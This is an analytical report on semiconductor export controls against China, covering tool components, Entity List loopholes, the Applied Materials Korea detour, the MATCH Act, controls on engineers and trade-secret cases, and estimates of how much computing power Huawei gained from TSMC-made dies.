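China's toolmakers depend on foreign components. A toolmaker often buys half or more of its parts from other companies, and some parts have only one good source. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and has told investors it would effectively have to shut down if Zeiss stopped supplying it. Chinese lithography companies have no comparable supplier, and the lack of good optics has pushed them toward less efficient designs.

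Components are much harder to police than finished machines. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so ASML knows where it delivered each one. A pump or a power supply fits in a crate and has many legitimate uses. The committee suggests asking toolmakers, in confidence, which parts are critical, and updating the list every year. A short list of parts with few suppliers would probably achieve more than a long one that customs officers can't enforce.

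For machines already in China, controls on servicing may matter more than controls on new sales. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts. American citizens and companies already need a license to provide either at an advanced Chinese factory. ASML has a repair center in Beijing, and in 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licenses to supply parts to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw, but ASML could send most items from the Netherlands without asking BIS.

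The committee claims that China's advanced chip production "would grind to a halt" without the five companies' sales. That overstates the effect of a ban on new machines alone, since the installed ones would keep working. The claim is more plausible for a ban that includes parts and repairs, though Chinese engineers would learn to do some of the work themselves. The committee also wants toolmakers to inspect factories regularly and check that nobody has moved a machine to a forbidden production line. That would be difficult under a service ban, because their engineers could no longer visit.

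### Sales to listed companies and their relatives

The committee's figures show how much the rules allowed. It did not look for illegal sales and doesn't allege any. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, together more than five times the American total. From 2022 to 2024, the American toolmakers' sales to such companies fell by 56 percent, while the two foreign toolmakers' sales more than tripled.

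The Entity List reduced sales by the companies that had to obey it, but foreign competitors were free to fill some of the gap. BIS also made exceptions. When it listed SMIC in December 2020, it said it would presume denial of license applications only for equipment that was uniquely necessary at 10 nanometers and below. Two toolmakers applied for 262 licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates over roughly the next four years, and BIS approved 149 of them. Those were probably for older production lines, but SMIC also runs newer ones, and many tools work on both.

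A bigger weakness is that new companies can take over from listed ones. In December 2022, BIS listed Pengxinwei, a chip factory working for Huawei. Its plant is close to newer factories in Huawei's network, and its owner, a company belonging to the Shenzhen city government, also owns two other chipmakers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. BIS didn't list those two until December 2024, when both were already among the top Chinese customers of all five toolmakers.

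Lam's sales show the pattern most clearly. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies on a list by February 2025, including those BIS had not yet listed, rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that Lam's sales shifted from listed factories to their substitutes, which was legal at the time.

The Affiliates Rule might not have covered these factories, because SwaySure and Pengxinxu are sister companies of Pengxinwei rather than its subsidiaries. To cover them, BIS would have had to list their common owner, an arm of a city government that also owns many unrelated businesses. This is the best argument for country-wide controls, under which a seller doesn't have to work out which companies are related.

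### The detour through Korea

Applied Materials broke the export rules, and its case shows how competition with foreign suppliers can tempt a company to do so. It makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In spring 2020 the company expected new restrictions on SMIC and began planning a "dual-build" process. Its factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would partly build each machine, then send it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish it, test it and ship it to China.

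The day after BIS sent its September 2020 letter requiring licenses for SMIC, an Applied Materials manager told employees to go "into hyper drive" on Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. The company shipped equipment for 54 implanters from Korea to SMIC without a license and tried to ship equipment for two more. At the same time, it was applying for licenses to send the same kind of equipment from Massachusetts.

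Applied Materials thought that finishing the machines in Korea took them outside the license requirement. Fenwick explains that a machine made abroad generally came under US law only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of its value. BIS did not consider these machines Korean because, according to Supply Chain Dive, production had begun in Massachusetts and Applied Materials had sent the other parts to Korea only to complete SMIC's orders. The company admitted the conduct when it agreed to the $252 million penalty.

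BIS has since extended its rules to certain foreign-made tools for SMIC, so a company would find it harder to defend using the same route today. According to the order, Applied Materials was worried that foreign competitors would take its business if BIS delayed or refused the licenses. If Japan and the Netherlands had at the same time barred their own companies from selling to SMIC, Applied Materials would have had less business to lose.

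### Foreign-owned factories in China

TSMC makes 16- and 28-nanometer chips in Nanjing, and Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China. These companies have strong reasons to protect their technology and obey US law, so they are much less likely than SMIC to divert a chipmaking tool. Their plants also give the US some leverage over Chinese customers, because TSMC must follow the foundry rules in Nanjing as it does in Taiwan.

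The danger here develops more slowly. The machines are on Chinese soil, where the government could seize them in a crisis, and Chinese engineers learn to run them. For years the three companies had standing US permission to bring in American equipment. BIS withdrew that permission at the end of 2025, so the companies now need licenses. BIS said it intended to grant licenses for keeping the plants running, but not for expanding or upgrading them.

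That seems a sensible line for allied controls as well. A total ban would hurt allies more than China, since the Korean plants supply memory worldwide, but an unlimited exemption would let foreign owners build in China what Chinese companies are not allowed to build.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close most of these gaps. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary in the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill would ban sales of the most essential tools to anywhere in China and other countries of concern. These tools include at least immersion DUV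 machines and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. As described, the ban would also cover TSMC's Nanjing plant unless the final text exempts it.

For a wider set of tools, the bill names five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It covers each company and its affiliates, not individual plants. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that supporters hope this will stop a company from buying tools for an old factory and moving them to an advanced one. Including Hua Hong is useful because SMIC has licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, according to 虎嗅网. The bill would also restrict servicing, and its findings state that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026).

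Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the US would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. This would in effect end the exemption that BIS gave Japan and the Netherlands in 2024. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a later president couldn't drop the controls without Congress, since they would be in a statute. This would protect them from being traded away in negotiations with China, but mistakes would take longer to fix.

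The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on December 9 to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Their main argument is that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies may export. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

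China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), and estimates of the sales at risk run from about $5.4 billion to $9 billion a year. But the investment research firm Morningstar thinks ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand is so strong. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink once said, similarly, that if China were shut out, the factories "would be built somewhere else". The financial objection is therefore weaker than the objection about sovereignty.

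The threat to allies could also backfire. The Netherlands' refusal to sell EUV machines is the most effective existing control on chipmaking tools, and it depends on Dutch officials being willing to enforce it. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the bill's breadth and its treatment of allies raise serious questions for transatlantic relations. But the committee complains that an allied rule loses much of its effect if it takes a year to update, and the rush to buy the NXT:1980i supports that. A deadline may be necessary, but a longer one, with compensation for lost sales, would be more likely to produce rules that allies enforce willingly.

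On December 8, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego was still saying that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027. That evening, congressional negotiators released the text of the annual defense bill, which included the MATCH Act and two bills about chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The defense bill was not yet law as of December 9.

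### Do tool controls help China's own toolmakers?

Critics argue that tool controls create customers for Chinese toolmakers. A factory that can buy from Applied Materials has little reason to struggle with an unproven Chinese machine. Once it can't, it has to buy the Chinese machine and help fix it, which gives the supplier the revenue and engineering feedback it needs to improve. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, as American controls tightened. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with links to Huawei, recently raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary.

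The committee replies that China was going to develop its own chipmaking tools anyway. The Chinese government set targets for domestic lithography machines in 2015, long before the broad controls, and its main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds. The committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could absorb much more money. Its reply is persuasive about funding but doesn't address the point about customers, because subsidies can't replace a demanding factory that uses the machines every day.

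The committee's better reply is that narrow controls help Chinese toolmakers more than broad ones do. If the US blocks only a few kinds of tool, Chinese companies can concentrate on replacing those and test their machines on production lines where all the other tools are foreign and work well. Broad allied controls force China to replace nearly everything at once, with fewer new factories in which to practice. Blocking components as well makes each tool harder to replace.

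How well a ban works depends on the tool. China's 2015 plan called for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025, but by October of that year no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable one, though SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype. A ban on lithography tools delays China by years, which matters much more than the extra encouragement it gives Chinese companies. Chinese toolmakers have gained most of their market share in other kinds of equipment, where a ban could give them customers while barely slowing the chip factories. To account for this, the committee suggests making licenses available where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in quantity. A similar exception would make the MATCH Act stronger and cost the allies less.

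## Can controls reach the engineers who know how to make advanced chips?

Governments can stop some engineers from helping Chinese chipmakers, mostly those who live within their borders, have a citizenship that the controls cover, or copy their employer's files. They have little power over an engineer who moves to China and works from memory. Since 2022, the United States has required its citizens to get a license for certain work that supports advanced Chinese chip factories. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely mainly on laws against theft and espionage.

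### What engineers know

A modern chip goes through roughly a thousand manufacturing steps. Each has a recipe, a list of settings such as gas flow, pressure, temperature and time. The company that sells an etching machine can suggest initial settings, but the best ones depend on the layers underneath and on the steps that follow, so every factory has to work out its own.

Suppose that an etching step has six settings with five plausible values each. The number of possible recipes is

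$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

An engineer who already knows the right values for four of the settings has only 25 combinations left to try. Factories use statistics to avoid testing every combination, but experience still saves a lot of time, because engineers may not discover a bad recipe until the wafer is finished weeks later.

Experienced engineers can also work out why dies fail. A ring of failed dies near the wafer's edge may point to uneven gas flow, while a fault in the same spot on every die suggests a damaged mask. If fixing such problems cut the density of defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimeter, the yield of a 665-square-millimeter accelerator die would rise from 26 to 51 percent, giving the factory almost twice as many working dies from the same machines.

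Engineers also know what doesn't work. A company rarely discloses which materials it tested for a year and abandoned, and nobody can identify them by taking its chips apart. An engineer who tells a new employer to skip those materials saves it a year of testing and leaves no evidence for a prosecutor to find.

No single engineer knows a whole chipmaking process, so a Chinese factory gains most by recruiting a team, or a leader who knows whom to recruit.

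### The US persons rule

American law already barred US citizens from knowingly helping certain foreign weapons programs. From October 12, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required "US persons" to get a license to support advanced chipmaking in China, even if they knew of no military use. BIS again cited China's fusion of civilian and military industry. It generally presumes that it will deny these licenses, and it expected the main part of the rule to add only five applications a year.

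The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) defines US persons as citizens, permanent residents, people with refugee or asylum status, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Taiwanese engineer with a green card therefore needs a license even while living in Shanghai.

The rule does not forbid Americans to work for a Chinese chipmaker. According to *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, as of August 2026 it applies to people who authorize or make deliveries to advanced factories, or who install or repair equipment there. It covers goods and technology that US export law doesn't otherwise control, such as a Japanese machine. Clerical work is exempt, as is work not directly related to supplying or servicing a specific item.

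The rule leaves out much of what makes an engineer valuable. An American at SMIC would need a license to repair an etching machine, and probably to hand over a foreign company's written recipe. But the rule might not apply if the same person explained in a meeting why a batch of wafers had failed.

The rule still had a large effect at first, partly because companies acted before they knew exactly what it covered. ASML told its American staff to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which factories were affected. The instruction also applied to foreigners living in the United States, according to the memo quoted by eeNews Europe. Pan, Cao and Qu reported that Lam Research was also pulling American engineers out of its Chinese operations. Factories run their machines around the clock, so output falls quickly when they lose the people who repair them.

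The Chinese memory maker YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American employees to stop developing machines and components, according to TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. Fudzilla reported that one anonymous senior YMTC engineer said some of those leaving had been key to the company's breakthroughs in memory. Nobody has published a count of how many Americans left the industry. Fortune (2022) wrote that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and professionals, who might have to choose between their citizenship and their jobs.

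Gerald Yin seems to have made that choice. He worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials before founding AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching machines, in 2004. When the rule came out, AMEC said that its business was "operating as normal", which the South China Morning Post described as playing down the impact of the restrictions.

Two AMEC executives with US citizenship later left their technical posts for what the company called personal reasons but stayed at AMEC in other roles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. In April 2025, AMEC disclosed that Yin had given up his US citizenship and regained Chinese citizenship, but it gave no reason (Zhang, 2025). If he did so because of the rule, then the rule led the United States to lose its legal hold over one of the most experienced people in the industry.

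BIS also narrowed the rule in 2023 to exempt individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or many allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the business. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS wanted to end discrimination against American employees of allied companies. This rule therefore lets an American at ASML do the same work in China as a Dutch colleague.

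| Engineer | Does the engineer need a license under the US persons rule? |
|---|---|
| An American at SMIC who repairs machines for advanced chips | Yes |
| An American at SMIC who only gives advice on yield | Possibly not |
| An American at ASML who repairs the same machines | No, since 2023 |
| A former American who now lives in China | No |
| A Taiwanese or Dutch citizen at SMIC, with no green card | No |

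### From Liang Mong-song to the 2-nanometer case

Liang Mong-song, who helped lead process development at TSMC, is the best-known engineer to move to a rival. He left TSMC in 2009 and formally joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometer chips.

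In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, which began making 14-nanometer chips two years later. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometers in about three years. He ended up staying. He was partly arguing for his own importance in the letter, and SMIC also had foreign machines, but few people doubt that he sped up its progress. The US rule wouldn't cover a Taiwanese engineer who made the same move today, unless the engineer had a green card or US citizenship.

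Taiwan has since toughened its laws considerably. It made trade-secret theft a specific crime in 2013, and a 2022 amendment to the National Security Act created a separate offense for "national core technologies", which include chip processes at 14 nanometers and below. Passing them to China can bring five to twelve years in prison.

Taiwan also restricts recruiters. Chinese companies need permission to do business there, and some have hidden their ownership to avoid asking for it. In March 2025 investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies after searching 34 sites and questioning 90 people. They alleged that SMIC had used a company in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that looked like an ordinary foreign investment. Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taipei charged a man with that offense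 in October 2026. They asked for 18 months in prison. These cases make recruiting in Taiwan riskier, but an engineer can still generally accept a job in China after an online interview.

The most important theft case so far didn't involve China. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. Starting in August 2023, he asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops and photographed the screens, hoping to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's advanced production lines. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's login and sent Chen Li-ming more photographs. The material included TSMC's 2-nanometer process and test results, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

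In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six. The Supreme Court rejected their appeals on July 30. Two other TSMC engineers received sentences of three and two years and didn't appeal. A Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*).

These sentences should deter others from photographing screens. But the prosecutors had unusually good evidence, and the defendants were in Taiwan, where the police could arrest them. If Chen Li-ming had used only what he remembered from TSMC at his new job, the case would have been far harder to prove.

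On July 20, 2026, Taiwan announced its first prosecution over core technologies allegedly meant for China. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, describes a former TSMC deputy manager accused of copying 21 confidential documents. The case came from an investigation into an alleged spy network with links to the Chinese military. Reports differ on the number of defendants. Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, counts four former TSMC employees. In August prosecutors charged a former engineer at the memory maker Nanya with secretly filming company information to get a well-paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026).

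### Korean memory and Dutch lithography

South Korea's main cases concern memory chips. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking memory technology to China's CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten people over a newer generation of Samsung's memory. They alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand. Security software can detect a large download or block a phone's camera, but it can't detect handwritten copying.

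South Korea changed its law in July 2025 to make such cases easier to prove. Prosecutors now have to show only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was the purpose of the leak. Companies in strategic industries may also ask designated experts to agree not to join a foreign competitor for a time after they leave.

The Netherlands has a harder problem because some of the engineers it worries about have already left. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The account comes mainly from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project.

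The recruits included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers. One received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, offering signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000 and help with buying a home. Two people familiar with the recruitment said some naturalized citizens of other countries had received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones, though China officially forbids dual citizenship.

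ASML told Reuters that it can't control where former employees work, though their contracts still require them to keep its secrets. European privacy law limits how far it can track them. Even winning in court may achieve little. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and continued to operate in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

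Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports one China watcher's view that the Dutch authorities were guilty of a "massive security failure". That seems harsh, since they had no general power to stop a retired engineer from taking a job in Shenzhen. A Rotterdam court did sentence a former ASML engineer to three years in prison in July 2025 for passing chipmaking information to Russia, but EU sanctions forbid technical help to Russia, and the EU has no comparable ban on helping Chinese chipmakers.

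### What allied rules would need to add

Controls could cover more nationalities if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each required their citizens and residents to get a license before working for an advanced Chinese chip factory or toolmaker. The rules would also have to cover advice on recipes and yield, since a rule limited to deliveries and repairs would miss much of what an engineer like Liang would offer.

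Tying the license to citizenship has a weakness, as Yin's case suggests. Allies could instead tie it to the work. Anyone who had developed an advanced process in Taiwan, or an EUV machine in the Netherlands, would then need permission for a few years after leaving, regardless of citizenship. A former employee who settled in China could ignore the rule, but would risk arrest on returning to visit family and might lose assets in Europe.

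Such a rule would have to allow for what people already know. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that an engineer who lawfully received a technology before a new control "retains knowledge" of it and needs no new license for that knowledge. Governments have more control over what employees learn next. ASML already limits its EUV secrets to selected staff. Dividing the knowledge among more people would make each departure less damaging but would also slow the work.

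Companies could pay people to wait. If 200 key engineers left TSMC each year and each received $200,000 a year for two years, the annual cost would be

$$200 \times \$200{,}000 \times 2 = \$80 \text{ million}$$

These numbers are only illustrative, but the total is about 0.1% of TSMC's average yearly revenue in 2023 and 2024. The company could stop paying anyone who joined a Chinese rival, even if no court could reach that person. The most sought-after engineers would still be tempted, because a Chinese signing bonus alone can exceed $400,000.

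### Jobs, suspicion and proof

Restrictions like these take away the right to use one's skills for another employer, which most engineers reasonably expect to have. Taiwan's own chip industry depended on that freedom. Morris Chang spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before he founded TSMC. A ban on working in China is narrower than a ban on changing jobs, but it may be almost as restrictive for an engineer with elderly parents in Shanghai. Any license system should therefore have short time limits, pay for engineers while they wait, and a right of appeal.

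Controls could also lead officials and employers to treat ethnic Chinese engineers as suspects. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases against academics had collapsed and critics had said it encouraged bias. The Dutch government plans to have research institutions screen people for access to sensitive technology, including those "at risk of being pressured", which could mean anyone with relatives in China.

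Treating skilled people as security risks can also drive them away. In 1950 the United States accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and held him under restrictions for five years. He then went to China and led its missile program. A Chinese-born engineer who can't get promoted in Veldhoven or Hsinchu because of such suspicion is easier for Chinese companies to recruit.

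Laws against theft are fairer in that they punish what a person did, but they require proof that a particular secret changed hands. Under a license requirement, prosecutors need to show only that the engineer did the work without permission. But the requirement also restricts people who would never have passed on a secret. That restriction is easiest to justify for a small group, such as the leaders of a new process or the designers of EUV light sources and optics, and much harder to justify for the thousands of engineers who keep ordinary production lines running.

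## How much has leaked, and how much did it matter?

Huawei probably received two to three million of the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. Packaged as accelerators, they offer about as much computing power as 600,000 to 850,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia ships that much computing power in about two weeks. The dies kept Huawei's Ascend line going for nearly two years while SMIC learned to make enough itself.

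### Do the estimates agree?

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, gives the lowest estimate. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei now had them all. SemiAnalysis estimates more than 2.9 million, and Lennart Heim's estimate is about the same. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Sophgo's wafers cost roughly $500 million.

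The two totals don't contradict each other, since 2.9 million is also more than two million. The $500 million allows a rough check on both. The number of dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately

$$\frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where $d$ is the wafer's diameter and $S$ is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and a die of 665 square millimeters, the size of the dies in the 910C, this gives

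$$106.3 - 25.8 \approx 80$$

Some of the 80 will be faulty. TSMC publishes neither its yield for this die nor its wafer prices, but if the $500 million is right, each total implies a price per wafer:

| Share of dies that work | Price per wafer if Huawei got 2 million | Price per wafer if Huawei got 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $6,900 |
| 70% | $14,000 | $9,700 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $12,400 |

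Outside estimates of TSMC's price for a 7-nanometer wafer have usually been near $10,000. At that price, Sophgo could have bought 50,000 wafers carrying four million dies. Half of the dies would have to work to reach two million, and 72 percent to reach 2.9 million. Both yields are believable for a mature process, so either total could be right. A total of five million would not be possible at that price, because it exceeds the number of dies on the wafers.

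It is also a weak test, because the $500 million and the 2.9 million come from the same firm. Epoch AI uses the $500 million too, but that doesn't make it a second measurement. The officials who spoke to CSIS are more likely to be an independent source. TSMC knows exactly how many dies it shipped and has been answering the US government's questions, so they may have seen its count. (The CSIS report isn't flawless. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* accepts its account of Huawei's stockpiling but finds several inaccuracies in it.)

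### From dies to computing power

A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two. In an earlier article, SemiAnalysis calculated that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That calculation uses every die, although packaging always ruins some. Two million dies would make a million 910Cs if none failed, so the 750,000 in Wccftech's headline implies that a quarter fail. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth fail.

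Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed, usually at 8 bits, by the H100's. The figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* imply that a 910B is worth about 0.34 of an H100 and a 910C about 0.77.

Huawei also needed four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for each die. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls took effect. That is 10.4 million stacks, enough for 2.6 million dies. Huawei could therefore have finished most of TSMC's dies with stockpiled memory, but it would have had none left for the dies it was getting from SMIC.

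| Assumption | Finished accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million dies, a quarter lost in packaging | 750,000 910Cs | About 580,000 |
| 2.9 million dies, no losses | 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs | About 1,080,000 |
| 2.9 million dies, a fifth lost in packaging | 640,000 910Bs and 840,000 910Cs | About 860,000 |
| 2.6 million dies, the most that 10.4 million HBM stacks allow, a fifth lost | 1.04 million 910Cs | About 800,000 |

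These are datasheet speeds, and chips run more slowly in practice. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, the figure in the last row would fall to about 620,000.

The dies were also a bargain. At $15 per gigabyte, a price that Epoch AI uses for smuggled memory, 10.4 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would cost about $2.5 billion. Huawei's wafers and memory together would then have cost about $3 billion, plus packaging, circuit boards and its own design work. By comparison, Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for Nvidia's H20s, which add up to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. (The H20 has fast memory and better software, so the comparison flatters the Ascend. Much of the price was also Nvidia's profit.)

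### How long did the stock last?

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Those accelerators contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million. On these figures, the dies from TSMC could have supplied every Ascend in both years.

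SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so some of TSMC's were probably left at the end of 2025. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected them to run out within nine months, or by June 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026 as well.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
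|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 910Cs account for more than a third of that computing power. The number with TSMC dies is not public, but Huawei's production in 2026 clearly still depended on foreign parts it had bought earlier.

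SemiAnalysis had predicted that Ascend production would drop sharply, to under a million in 2026, unless Huawei got more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher and matches Huawei's expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The 950PR, which uses slower memory, explains most of the difference. SemiAnalysis had considered such memory unsuitable for leading models, but half of the Ascends expected in 2026 use it. As a result, the average Ascend is weaker in 2026, worth about 0.59 of an H100, down from 0.69 in 2025.

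Without TSMC, Huawei would have had to get all of these dies from SMIC. If SMIC's process left 0.2 flaws per square centimeter (an illustrative figure), only 21 dies on each wafer would work, and SMIC would need about 137,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies. That would take three months of SMIC's entire capacity at 7 nanometers and below as of the end of 2025, and it had less capacity in 2024.

TSMC's dies were therefore most useful to Huawei in 2024 and early 2025. After that, memory probably limited Huawei's output more than dies did, so extra dies from TSMC would have added little, though they could have freed capacity at SMIC for other customers.

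TSMC's dies may also have helped Huawei improve its software, a more lasting gain than the computing power they provided. Epoch AI expects the Ascend's software to improve as Chinese AI companies use the chips and report problems. The dies put hundreds of thousands of extra Ascends into customers' hands, so that process probably started earlier.

### How does the leak compare with other sources?

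ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators imported lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Accelerators smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Accelerators from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
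| Accelerators rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies need. Its author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Much of the third category, which ChinaTalk describes as homegrown, may have been made in Taiwan. Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs make up 78 percent of it. They contain about 1.9 million dies, and making them took about 2.4 million, including those lost in packaging. SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC supplied more than that. If all the dies in these chips came from TSMC, Sophgo's order provided a quarter of China's computing power. The true share is lower because SMIC made some of the dies.

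Other Chinese designers are far behind. The largest, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are weak and amount to only 70,500 H100-equivalents. Cambricon's 170,000 chips amount to about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, whose dies SMIC makes. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 540,000 H100s. SMIC would therefore supply Huawei in one year with about two-thirds as much computing power as the entire leak from TSMC did.

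ChinaTalk's count doesn't include the H200s that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 under the relaxed license policy. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter. If each chip cost $30,000 (an assumption), the quarter's sales would equal 80,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the Sophgo leak. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company's forecast no longer included such sales, according to *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (Caixin, 2026).

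Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that accelerators equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's and about equal to the computing power of the Ascends made from TSMC's dies. The smuggled accelerators include many of Nvidia's newer B200s, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

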